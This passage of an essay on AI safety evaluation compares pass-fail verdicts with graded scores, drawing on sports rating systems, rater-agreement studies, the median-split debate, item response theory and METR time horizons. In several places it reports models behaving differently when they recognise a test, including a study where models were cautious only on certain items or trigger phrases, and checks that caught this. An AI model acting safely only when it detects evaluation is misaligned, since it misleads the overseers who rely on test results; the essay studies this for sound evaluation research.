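The share of games won gives a less precise estimate of a team's strength, μ/σ. For an evenly matched team, this share has variance 0.25/n. A small increase in μ/σ raises the chance of winning by 0.399 times as much, the height of the standard normal curve at its centre. Dividing the variance of the share by 0.399² gives the variance of the strength estimate, 1.57/n. Each win or loss therefore carries 1/1.57, or 0.637, as much information as a margin, the same factor that Cohen found for a cut at the mean. Thirty wins and losses carry about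 as much information as 19 margins. For a team strong enough to win 84% of its games, the factor is 0.44, so 30 results carry about as much information as 13 margins.

The NBA data come close to this. Points after a fifth of the season, about 16 games, predicted the remaining games with an average squared error of 0.0123. Win-loss records after three-tenths, about 25 games, had an error of 0.0125. Points did about as well with two-thirds as many games, though the two forecasts cover slightly different stretches of the season.

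### Rating systems with and without margins

Season averages ignore the strength of a team's opponents, which rating systems try to take into account. *Ranking rankings* (Barrow, Drayer and colleagues, 2013) compared two versions of each of eight such systems, one using only wins and losses and the other using score differences, on 222 seasons of professional and college sport. It divided each season's games into 20 parts and predicted each part from the other 19, so no game was used to predict itself, although some predictions used later games. The versions using score differences usually predicted better in college football and college basketball, but the abstract reports no such result for the NBA or MLB.

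The number of games may explain the difference. An MLB team plays 162 games a season and an NBA team plays 82. Feldman (2026), in *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings*, counts 12 or 13 for each of the 136 teams in the top tier of college football. Most of those teams never play each other, and with so few games connecting them, luck in wins and losses has little chance to even out. *Comparing Powerwise (PWR) and the NCAA Power Index (NPI)* (2026), which advocates a goal-based rating for college lacrosse, makes the same argument against discarding goal differences when games are already scarce.

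Individual sports offer another comparison. The Elo system, first designed for chess, gives each player a rating and calculates an expected result, between 0 and 1, from the difference between two players' ratings. After the match, each rating changes in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected results. A narrow win counts as 1 and so does a crushing one. Kovalchik (2020), in *Extension of the Elo rating system to margin of victory*, tried four ways of adding the margin in men's tennis. Every version that used statistics from within sets predicted better than standard Elo. Kovalchik's preferred version changes a player's rating by

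K₁ × (actual margin − expected margin) + K₂ × (actual result − expected result),

where K₁ and K₂ set how strongly the rating responds to each. A player who wins by less than expected can therefore lose rating points.

*Player Ratings Tables Go Live!* (2019), a post on Kovalchik's website, compares five margins on men's matches from 2016 to 2018. Forecasts based on the difference in games won did well at every level of the tour, but those based on the difference in sets won did worse than standard Elo. The winner of a best-of-three match always takes two sets, so the margin in sets can only be one or two and adds little information to the result. A system that uses both the result and the set margin counts almost the same evidence twice and becomes overconfident.

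Szczecinski (2020) found in *G-Elo* that the benefit also depends on the sport. This system sorts margins into bands instead of using their exact values. For English Premier League football, the bands separate draws from wins by one goal, two goals, and three or more. Szczecinski set up the system on five seasons and tested it on the second half of each of the next five. In the Premier League, adding the bands improved the probabilities very slightly, reducing an average penalty for bad forecasts from 0.974 to 0.968, but the number of correctly predicted results fell from 517 to 512 out of 950. In American football's National Football League (NFL), the penalty fell from 0.630 to 0.622 and correct predictions rose from 408 to 426 out of 640. Chance could account for some of those 18 additional correct predictions.

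Margins add less information in English football because so many games are close. In the five seasons Szczecinski used to set up the system, 26% of games were draws and 37% ended with a one-goal difference. By comparison, less than a third of NFL games finished within five points.

### Capping and compressing large margins

Capping a team's margins at one point reduces them to a win-loss record, with every win counted as +1 and every loss as −1. A plain point differential has no cap, and many rating systems use a cap somewhere in between. *Introducing Powerwise (PWR)* (2025), the original proposal for the lacrosse rating, caps the margin at seven goals, partly so that strong teams have no reason to run up the score. The rating's designers chose seven by intuition.

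Limiting how much a single game counts can also improve the forecast, because a few lopsided games can otherwise outweigh many close ones. A 20-1 win in baseball adds as much to a team's run differential as 19 one-run wins, though the last ten runs are little evidence of how good the team is. FanGraphs' *Checking in on Pythagoras* applies the Pythagorean formula to each game separately and adds up the results, so a 10-1 win counts as 0.985 of a win and a 20-1 win as 0.996. In seasons from 2010 to 2024, excluding the shortened 2020 season, this method predicted second-half records from first-half games better than the other estimators FanGraphs tried, including the team's actual first-half record.

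With the same exponent, this method also reduces the weight of very close wins. A 5-4 win counts as about 0.60 of a win, instead of the full win it counts as in the record. This makes sense if close games are largely luck, and Mains reports in *One-run games and in-season variance* that a team's record in one-run games barely persists. The compressed score treats a blowout as stronger evidence than a narrow win, but limits how much it can count.

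Bands work similarly. Szczecinski notes that they stop rare, extreme scores from distorting the ratings and let an expert correct a misleading margin. In ice hockey, for example, a losing team often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker near the end, and the opponent scores into the empty net. An expert could move such a game down a band. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (2026) also accounts for expectations, so the effect of a 4-0 win depends on how surprising it was.

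Capping the margin of victory can also remove useful information. In KenPom's data, the relationship between the margin in the first game and the margin in the rematch is close to a straight line, and teams that won by 40 did better in the rematch than teams that won by 30. KenPom attributes this to players still trying in lopsided games, and to coaches differing less than fans think in how early they bring on substitutes. It makes an exception for mismatches, where an 80-point win over a very weak team may mean no more than a 60-point win. Analysts have to work out from past results how much to compress large margins, and the right amount for baseball may not suit basketball.

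### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

A win-loss record is a share of games won, so it resembles a harmful-response rate more than an overall verdict. Each game corresponds to one response, the win or loss to the judge's pass-fail label, and the margin to a severity rating. Most of the sports studies therefore compare two graded scores, one built from binary labels and the other from graded labels. They are most relevant to whether judges should rate how harmful each response is. Passing a whole evaluation is more like reaching the play-offs, which Tampa Bay did in 2011 with 91 wins while Boston missed out with 90. KenPom's table is more relevant to overall verdicts, because it compares a single game's result with its margin.

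A safety test may also have many more trials than a season has games, and margins help most when games are scarce. If a model gives harmful answers to 300 of 1,000 prompts, the failure rate is already fairly precise, and severity ratings would do little to sharpen it. If it gives only 2 harmful answers, the count is as unreliable as a win-loss record from the first weeks of a season, and grading the near-failures could add much more.

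In one respect, sport probably understates how much information a pass-fail verdict loses. Every game without a draw has one winner and one loser, so the cut-off falls in the middle of the range of margins, where it loses the least information. Safety limits often fall in the tail. If KenPom's table recorded only whether the home team had won the first game by more than 30 points, as 2% of teams did, that verdict would explain about 14% as much of the variation in rematch margins as the ten bands do. A plain win or loss explains 67% as much.

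A team wins by scoring more points than its opponent, and points also decide the next game. A harmful-response rate can likewise determine whether a model passes a safety evaluation, but the later harm is a different quantity. For example, a test might count harmful answers to written prompts, while the forecaster wants to know how often an agent will misuse a password. The sports data can't show how well the rate of harmful answers predicts the rate of password misuse.

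The next game also resembles the last, with the same rules and often similar opponents. Even in sport, forecasts are less accurate when conditions change. In the NBA study, the correlation between past and future results fell most for the best teams late in the season, possibly because they rested their best players once they had secured play-off places. For an AI model, conditions can change more between testing and use. Users make requests that the test left out, attackers look for weaknesses, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a very low harmful-response rate could mislead a forecaster at least as much as a pass would.

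A team's ability changes slowly within a season. A released AI model may be even more stable, since its developer can leave it unchanged for months, although new tools or safeguards can alter what it does. The comparison doesn't hold for the model's successor, which the developer may have trained to avoid the failures the test found. The closest sporting parallel to that case is Kline's test of prediction from one season to the next, in which the margin added almost nothing.

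Sports analysts needed thousands of games to learn how to use margins. They found that a team's ratio of points scored to points allowed best predicts its ratio of wins to losses when raised to a power of about 1.8 in baseball and 14 in basketball, and that early-season forecasts need a large correction towards the average. A dozen AI models are too few to estimate such adjustments, so it would be a mistake to assume that a model with twice the harmful-response rate will do twice as much harm in use.

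Even in sport, the measure that predicts better isn't necessarily the one an institution should use. Feldman separates forecasting from deciding which teams have earned a place in a championship. The committee for the US college basketball tournament relies more on wins and losses to choose the teams, and more on predictive ratings to place them in the draw.

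## The case for pass-fail verdicts

A developer has to either release a model or hold it back, and defenders of pass-fail verdicts prefer to set the rule for that decision early and in public. They also argue that judges apply yes-or-no labels more consistently than long scales, that the numbers on many scales have no fixed meaning, and that developers can game a published score.

### A limit fixed in advance

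Model C, in the earlier example, gave harmful answers to 5.2% of test prompts when the limit was 5%. By the time the developer learns this, it has spent months and a lot of money on the model, and every excuse will sound reasonable. It can say that the judge was strict, that a few prompts were odd, or, correctly, that 5.2% is hardly different from 4.8%. Such excuses are harder to use if the developer announced the limit before the test, because outsiders can see that the model exceeded it.

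This protection comes from announcing the rule, but a developer can issue a verdict without announcing one. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes an ability, helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons, rather than a score on any test. That wording has the advantage of describing the danger itself. But it also contributed to Mowshowitz's complaint about Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic had published a verdict without publicly committing to a figure.

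Outsiders also need the score to enforce a limit. If the developer publishes only "pass", rather than "48 harmful answers out of 1,000, limit 50", they can't check whether it followed its own rule.

The developer can deal with the excuse about noise by writing the uncertainty into the rule. Suppose the rule requires the developer to show with 95% confidence that the model's true rate of harmful answers is below 5%. On 1,000 prompts, that allows at most 38 harmful answers, because a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would give 38 or fewer only about 4% of the time. Models B and C, with 48 and 52, would both fail. A model with a true rate of 4% would also fail about six times in ten, but its developer can run a bigger test. On 10,000 prompts, the limit rises to roughly 460 harmful answers, or 4.6%, and the 4% model would almost always pass.

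The argument from commitment is therefore a reason to publish, before the results arrive, the limit, the size of the test and how error will be handled, but it is not a reason to discard the score afterwards.

### Whether judges agree more on yes or no

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues*, chose binary labels to judge a chatbot's replies to people in crisis. The judge answers five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply checks for a risk of suicide, and adds up the answers. Six mental health professionals who labelled a sample reached a kappa of 0.697, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Cai and colleagues say that binary scoring makes judgements more consistent, but they cite earlier studies for this.

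People can also agree fairly well on longer scales. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 15 people rated each sentence's toxicity from 1 to 7, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68. Ten people rating sentiment on the same scale reached 0.86. We can't tell from these figures whether two options are better than seven, because the tasks and statistics differ from those of Cai and colleagues. But the gap between toxicity and sentiment shows that agreement depends heavily on what people are rating.

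*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares three numerical scales, including 0–5 and 0–100, and finds that language models agree best with people on the 0–5 scale. On that scale, panels of language models were about as consistent as panels of people when rating toxicity (0.963 against 0.953, where 1 is perfect), but much less consistent when rating the quality of summaries (0.573 against 0.930). These results support using a short scale rather than a very long one, but they do not show that a scale with only two options would be better still.

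A fairer comparison would use the same judges and the same responses. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled 35,005 responses to harmful requests as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Larsen published the counts for every combination of labels, so a reader can merge two labels and recalculate the agreement.

| Labels | Responses with the same label from both judges | Kappa |
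|---|---|---|
| Refusal, partial help, full compliance | 89.1% | 0.62 |
| Refusal, or any help | 92.2% | 0.72 |
| Full compliance, or anything less | 94.2% | 0.55 |

Raw agreement rises in both binary versions, since merging labels can't turn an agreement into a disagreement. Kappa rises in only one of them. It falls when the cut-off separates full compliance from anything less, because full compliance is rare and two judges who almost always answered "anything less" would agree most of the time by chance. With half credit for near-misses, kappa for the three labels is 0.66, between the values for the two binary versions. The judges chose from three labels, and they might have agreed more if Larsen had asked them a yes-or-no question from the start.

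Even a perfectly reliable binary label can be a worse predictor than an imperfect graded rating. Suppose severity follows a bell curve, and a judge who never makes a mistake reports only whether each response is above or below average. By Cohen's formula, that label captures 64% of the variation in severity. A graded rating captures more if over 64% of its variation reflects real differences in severity. Using alpha as a rough estimate of that share, the toxicity ratings are just above 64%. If the cut-off is 2 standard deviations from the average, the perfect label captures only 13%, and even a poor rating would capture more.

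A yes-or-no label is better than a graded scale when the scale is so vague that judges mostly guess. To find out which scales are that vague, an evaluator has to collect and keep graded ratings from several judges.

### Labels that change between runs

Larsen's main experiment appears to support binary labels. Four small open models each responded 20 times to each of 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is). A prompt "flipped" if its 20 labels were not all the same. With three labels, an average of 24.9% of prompts flipped across the models. With two, the figure fell to 17.8% when partial help counted as unsafe and to 11.4% when it counted as safe.

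Merging two labels can lower the flip rate or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. If all 20 responses to a prompt have the same label, they still match after the merge, and a prompt whose responses had only the two merged labels stops counting as a flip. An evaluator who gave every response the same label would get a flip rate of 0% and learn nothing about the model. The drop in flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4% therefore doesn't show that binary labels predict later behaviour better.

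Many flips in verdict reflect how the model behaves. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. The majority verdict is unsafe if partial answers count as unsafe (17 of 20 responses), but safe if they count as safe (12 of 20). The three counts are more useful to a forecaster, who can estimate from them that the next person to ask has about a 40% chance of getting full instructions.

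People who want a harmful answer can also keep asking. Of the 3,504 prompt-model combinations, 454 produced full compliance at least once. For these, Larsen calculates a median expected number of attempts before the first success of 2. That calculation requires each prompt's compliance rate, which a single verdict per prompt would not have shown.

Other flips are the judge's mistakes. At the lowest temperature, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but for 9 of those prompts the Claude judge didn't give all five the same label. Merging labels has the advantage of removing some of this noise.

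The definition of harm matters too. Among 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89% had fewer than 16 matching labels out of 20, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the models are unsure whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. A clearer rule might resolve that uncertainty, but a binary label would not. An evaluator who stores all three counts can still publish the steadier binary figure and recalculate it if the definition of harm changes.

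### Scales without a unit

A margin of two points means little unless a point has the same meaning everywhere on the scale. Severity scales rarely come with that assurance, and only 14 of the 36 that Yu and colleagues found had a principled justification. A reader commenting on Gelman's *Gary McClelland agrees with me* argues that a tenth of a mile is the same length on any road, but the difference between 4.2 and 4.3 on a psychological questionnaire may not correspond to any consistent difference in behaviour. This objection applies mainly to severity ratings, because a harmful-response rate has a unit: the response.

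Severity scores may show only which responses are worse, not by how much, and this is a serious objection to averaging them. Suppose every response from model D scores 5, while half of model E's score 2 and half score 7. D averages 5 and E averages 4.5, so D looks worse. But if only the order matters, an evaluator could replace 7 with 20 and raise any higher scores to keep the order. E would then average 11 and look far worse than D. A pass-fail cut-off between 5 and 6 avoids this problem, because none of D's responses and half of E's exceed it under either numbering.

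The number of responses at each grade also doesn't depend on how the grades are numbered, and anyone who has those counts can apply any cut-off to them. Evaluators can therefore avoid the problem by publishing the counts instead of an average. With enough data, researchers could even give the grades a meaningful unit by measuring how often each one precedes real harm. The objection still applies to averages reported to two decimal places.

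### The median-split dispute

In a debate among consumer psychologists about binary measures, Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015) defended the median split, which divides participants into two groups at the median of a trait, such as how much they enjoy thinking. *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties* calls the split "absolutely as good as" the continuous measure, but only when the researcher measures one trait, assigns a treatment at random so that it is uncorrelated with the trait, and wants to compare groups.

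This conclusion comes from simulations with 10,000 samples for each combination of settings. Splitting the trait did not create false treatment effects when the other predictor was a randomly assigned treatment. But the split distorted the results when the two predictors were correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, it raised the other predictor's coefficient from 0.199 to 0.242.

But the same simulations show that splitting a variable causes the usual drop in its own coefficient. With uncorrelated predictors, the coefficient fell from 0.300 to 0.240, a ratio of 0.8, as Cohen's formula predicts. Iacobucci and colleagues accept that splitting reduces statistical power, and reply that researchers can collect larger samples. That may be practical with survey participants, but researchers back-testing AI models can't easily find more models.

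The journal published two replies. In *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology*, McClelland, Lynch and colleagues (2015) dispute the conceptual arguments and report technical errors in the simulations. Gelman's post *Beyond the median split* quotes their conclusion that "there are no real benefits to median splits, and there are real costs". Rucker, McShane and Preacher (2015) recommend analysing the continuous variable with regression even when Iacobucci and colleagues' conditions hold. In their rebuttal, *The median split*, Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015) maintain that neither reply threatens their findings for uncorrelated variables.

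McClelland later explained one source of error on Gelman's blog. If a researcher splits two predictors with a correlation of 0.5 at their medians, the correlation between them falls to 0.33, and the analysis credits each predictor with part of the other's effect. Suppose harm in use depends on a model's capability but not on its safety score. After both splits, the safety score would still appear to have a fifth as much influence as capability. This does not refute the original defence, because Iacobucci and colleagues advise against splitting correlated predictors. The loss of precision is harder for them to answer, because it also occurs when predictors are uncorrelated. In a simulation of that case, *Using Bayesian regression to test hypotheses about relationships between parameters and covariates* found that the evidence for a real effect, measured as a ratio of probabilities, was typically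 about 17 times stronger with the full scores than with median splits.

Defenders also value median splits because readers easily understand a comparison of "high" and "low" groups. McClelland answers that a researcher can fit a line to the full scores and use it to predict each group's average. The reader gets the same simple comparison, with a smaller margin of error. Gelman suggests that anyone who insists on groups should use three and compare the top with the bottom, though he prefers to keep the continuous data.

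DeCoster, Iselin and Gallucci (2009), in *A Conceptual and Empirical Examination of Justifications for Dichotomization*, had already tested such defences more widely. They asked 66 researchers who had dichotomised their data to explain why, and asked 53 authors from a methods journal when a binary measure might outperform a continuous one. In simulations based on their answers, continuous measures performed better in most circumstances.

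The loss in real data can exceed Cohen's estimate. Morera, Dane’el and colleagues (2023), in *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, tested how well health literacy predicted whether 612 people could read food labels accurately. The full score explained 8.8% of the variation. Splitting the scores so that 31% of people fell in the "high" group reduced this to 2.0%, whereas Cohen's formula would give about 5%. The relationship was curved, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Accuracy rose with literacy at low scores and levelled off around 6 and 7, and the cut-off fell between those two scores.

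Iacobucci and colleagues defend the median split, but they recommend the continuous measure for anyone interested in differences between individuals. A forecast of how one particular model will behave concerns an individual, so they would advise a forecaster to keep the continuous score.

### Estimating first and deciding last

Decision theorists can accept that release is a yes-or-no choice and still object to turning the evidence into a verdict too early. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, separates estimating a probability from deciding what to do about it. Applied to release, the estimate is q, the probability that the model would cause serious harm. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the developer withholds a safe model, and let M be the cost of a miss, meaning it releases a harmful one. Withholding the model has an expected cost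 of (1 − q)F, and releasing it has an expected cost of qM. The two are equal when

q = F / (F + M),

so the developer should withhold the model if q is at or above this value. If a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the cut-off is 5%. If it is 99 times as costly, the cut-off is 1%.

The best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of error is, which differs between users. Suppose a developer passes any model with less than a 20% chance of causing serious harm, and two models pass, one with a 1% chance and the other with 19%. A hospital considers serious harm 19 times as bad as rejecting a safe model, so its cut-off is 5%. If it knows only that both models passed and that such models average 10%, it will reject both. Counting the rejection of a safe model as a loss of 1, its average expected loss is 0.90 per model. If it knows each model's probability, it will use the first and reject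 the second, and the average falls to 0.50. The developer can't solve this for every customer by changing its cut-off, because customers weigh the two errors differently.

Gans studies a related choice in training prediction algorithms. Designers can give some errors more weight during training, or they can train the algorithm to estimate probabilities and account for how serious each error is later. Gans proves that the second approach is at least as good for every decision problem, provided that weighting errors during training makes extra information less valuable to the algorithm. Some weightings don't meet this condition, so designers have to check it.

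Safety evaluators cannot yet set limits on the probability of serious harm. A harmful-response rate of 4.8% does not mean a 4.8% chance of serious harm, and estimating that chance from the rate would require a record of past scores and what the models later did. Until that record exists, developers will have to set limits on the raw scores, and they can build the record only if they keep those scores.

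Gans makes an exception for people who find probabilities hard to use. If they would apply a cut-off badly, an algorithm that already accounts for how bad each kind of error is can lead to better decisions. A release committee facing a deadline and a disappointing score may well apply a cut-off badly. The developer could give the committee only the verdict from the published rule, and give the score to forecasters and outside auditors.

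## A middle view: graded scores built from pass-fail items

A harmful-response rate already turns yes-or-no labels into a graded score. People who take the middle view would build most safety evaluations this way. They would mark each item pass or fail, because a simple label may help judges agree, but would set a cut-off for the total only when somebody has to make a decision.

A single pass-fail label shows only which side of a cut-off a response fell on, but evaluators can combine several hundred labels to estimate fairly precisely where a model falls on a graded scale. They can collect these labels by sampling each prompt many times, using items of known difficulty, or setting tasks that range from very easy to very hard.

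### Repeated sampling

An evaluator estimates a prompt's elicitation probability by sending the prompt to the model n times and dividing the number of failures by n. If the true probability is 30%, 100 samples will usually give an estimate within 9 percentage points of it.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compares sampling each prompt many times with a shallower test, which took three samples per prompt at temperature 0, the least random setting. The prompts were 90 requests from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, with five from each of 18 risk categories. A language model judged the responses, which scored 1 if safe, 0.5 if they lacked a clear refusal, and 0 if harmful or incoherent. On the shallower test, two of the four models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, averaged 0.978 and 0.989, so they looked almost equally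 safe. With 100 samples per prompt at the same temperature, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%.

Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hid the difference, but the number of samples can't be the whole explanation. Extra samples make an average more precise but don't systematically raise or lower it. Under the same scoring rule, the labels from the deeper test give Gemma an average of about 0.876 and GPT-OSS about 0.924, so three samples per prompt should have produced similar figures, give or take 0.03. Something else probably differed between the two tests, and Broadwater doesn't say what.

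For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the deeper test, which took more samples of each prompt. A prompt that fails one time in a hundred will produce three clean samples 97% of the time, but 100 clean samples only 37% of the time. An evaluator who records whether each prompt ever failed will therefore get worse results just by taking more samples, and can avoid this by recording the failure rate instead.

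How to spend a fixed number of samples depends on the forecast. Suppose an evaluator tests m prompts n times each. Let B be the variance of the true failure rates across prompts, and W the average of p(1 − p) within prompts. The variance of the overall rate, as an estimate for all requests of that kind, is

B/m + W/(mn).

Extra samples per prompt reduce only the second term. If Gemma always failed on the same 19.5% of prompts and never on the rest, its 9,000 responses would estimate the average no more precisely than 90 would, and the standard error would be 4.2 percentage points. If every prompt failed 19.5% of the time, the standard error would be 0.4 points. An evaluator who wants to forecast the average should usually add prompts. Adding samples per prompt helps to find the most dangerous prompts, and researchers also use the elicitation probabilities of those prompts to forecast rare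 failures.

Repeated sampling is cheap when answers are short. Broadwater estimates that testing a model on 225 prompts would cost $0.95 with 50 samples per prompt, compared with $0.06 for three.

However many samples the evaluator takes, the result still depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater applied three definitions to the same responses.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
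|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful content, no clear refusal or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma often failed to refuse clearly, while most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish. A forecaster worried about dangerous instructions would use the first row, but the headline figures come from the third, which counts gibberish the same as instructions for making a weapon.

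### Item response theory

A failure rate gives every prompt the same weight, although failing a prompt that nearly every model handles safely is a worse sign than failing one that defeats most of them. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams and aptitude tests, takes the difficulty of each item into account. In its most common form for AI tests,

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

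Here θ (theta) is the model's position on the scale the test measures, such as how consistently it refuses harmful requests. The item's difficulty, b, is the point on that scale at which a model passes the item half the time. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. Researchers estimate these values together from a table of which models passed which items.

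Each item therefore works like a cut-off at b, except that chance also affects whether a model passes. A single cut-off can't distinguish between models above it, but items of different difficulties set cut-offs all along the scale. Together, they can recover much of the information that a single overall verdict would lose.

An item's information measures how much its result narrows the estimate of θ. It equals the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the result. The slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so the information is

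a²P(1 − P).

The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

When a = 1, an item whose difficulty matches the model has a P of 0.5 and provides 0.25 units of information. An item three units too easy (P = 0.953) or too hard (P = 0.047) provides only 0.045, so the matched item is about 5.5 times as informative. A hundred matched items would give θ a standard error of 0.2. The same precision would take about 550 items that were three units off, or about 10,000 that were six units off.

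### Whether one total is enough

The formula assumes that one scale explains the results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. The study estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller set of factors underlying the results of the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

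The first of the three factors is called refusal strictness. Models that did well on HarmBench, which tests whether they refuse harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to strictness, and the third, contextual harm, was moderately correlated with it.

An average of all eight benchmarks is a graded score, but it is hard to interpret because a model can raise it by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Separate scores would be more useful to forecasters who want to know whether the model will help criminals or whether it will annoy ordinary users.

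In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem within HarmBench itself. They fitted scales to the results of 81 models, holding back a fifth of the responses for testing. Separate scales for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text predicted the held-back responses better than any single scale. The copyright scale differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the model memorised it.

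Fonseca Rivera and colleagues can't settle whether there are two factors or three, since their statistical criteria disagree. They also warn that their results don't show that the benchmarks predict safety in deployment. The factors describe how models differ on tests, and researchers would still have to compare those differences with how the models behave later.

Labels can also change between runs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reran some models on the same items. On a benchmark whose judge applies a cut-off to a similarity score, the typical model got a different label on 25% of items, compared with 2.8% on another benchmark with a more stable judge. Pass-fail items are a poor basis for a graded score when many responses lie close to the judge's cut-off.

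Keeping each item's label also lets evaluators look for unusual patterns of passes, which can't be seen in the total score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models followed this instruction on every item, others only on the kind of harm they handled worst or when a trigger phrase appeared. A check for unlikely patterns, such as passing hard items while failing easy ones, caught at least 90% of the selective cases but only 35% of the models that were cautious throughout. Comparing θ with an earlier estimate caught most of the rest. The checks wrongly flag some normal models (10% for the pattern check), and the researchers haven't shown that the checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

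### Shorter tests and crowded scores

Badly matched items carry little information, so an evaluator can skip many of them. In adaptive testing, a computer estimates θ after each response and chooses the most informative item to ask next. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried this on six benchmarks. On AIR-BENCH 2024, the ranking of models from six adaptively chosen items had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all 5,694 items, compared with 0.73 for six random items.

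Adaptive items had a smaller advantage on other benchmarks. Random items matched them on HarmBench, and on AIR-BENCH once the test had about 50 items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise found that ten adaptive items beat ten random ones on several benchmarks, but that 50 random items did at least as well on five of the eight. An evaluator who uses fewer items could sample each prompt more often. But a short test can only reproduce the full benchmark's results, including any errors in how they predict later behaviour.

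A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that most models score near the top, and a floor effect occurs when nearly every model fails. Ceiling effects are common in safety testing. Stewart and colleagues started with four sets of harmful requests. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every item, and average pass rates were between 92% and 94%. Only the fourth, HarmBench, with an average of 67%, left enough variation to analyse.

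Spagliardi and colleagues argue that item response theory can separate models with near-perfect scores. On a set of 1,000 prompts written by human red-teamers, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The raw scores already contained much of this detail, since a score of 0.957 means 43 failures and a score of 0.999 means one. On every benchmark, ranking the models by θ gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by raw score.

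The estimates are also least precise for the safest models. When P is close to 1 and a is 1, an item's information is close to 1 − P, the chance of failing it, so the total information is roughly the expected number of failures. A model expected to fail one item has a standard error of about 1 unit, compared with 0.16 for a model expected to fail 43. Converting scores to θ puts more distance between the best models, but evaluators need harder items or more samples to tell which of them is safer.

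### Difficulty ladders

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, builds its best-known score from tasks that range from seconds to many hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which are mainly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and scores each run as a success or failure. Finally, it fits a curve to the agent's chance of success, p, on tasks that take a human t minutes:

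log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The constant α describes how capable the agent is, and β describes how much its success falls each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is 0.5. The left side is then zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. For a hypothetical agent with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, the 50% horizon is 64 minutes, and the 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds four times out of five, is about 13 minutes.

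Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the time-horizon method is a form of item response theory in which the time a task takes humans serves as its difficulty. Time horizons are measured in minutes or hours, which partly answers the complaint that graded scales have no unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave the best models of the time a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. It estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and were becoming harder to measure.

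A model may always succeed on some tasks at its 50% horizon and always fail on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone planning to use it on a particular task would need its results on similar tasks.

An extra hour of time horizon, or even a doubling, does not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 AI models and found that it hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) estimates that reasonable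 alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The trend is steadier than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So the time horizon may be a better guide to how fast AI is improving than to what a given model can do.

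A graded score also can't reliably measure ability beyond its hardest items. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model. METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours from that task set were unreliable, and the November 2026 update added much longer tasks.

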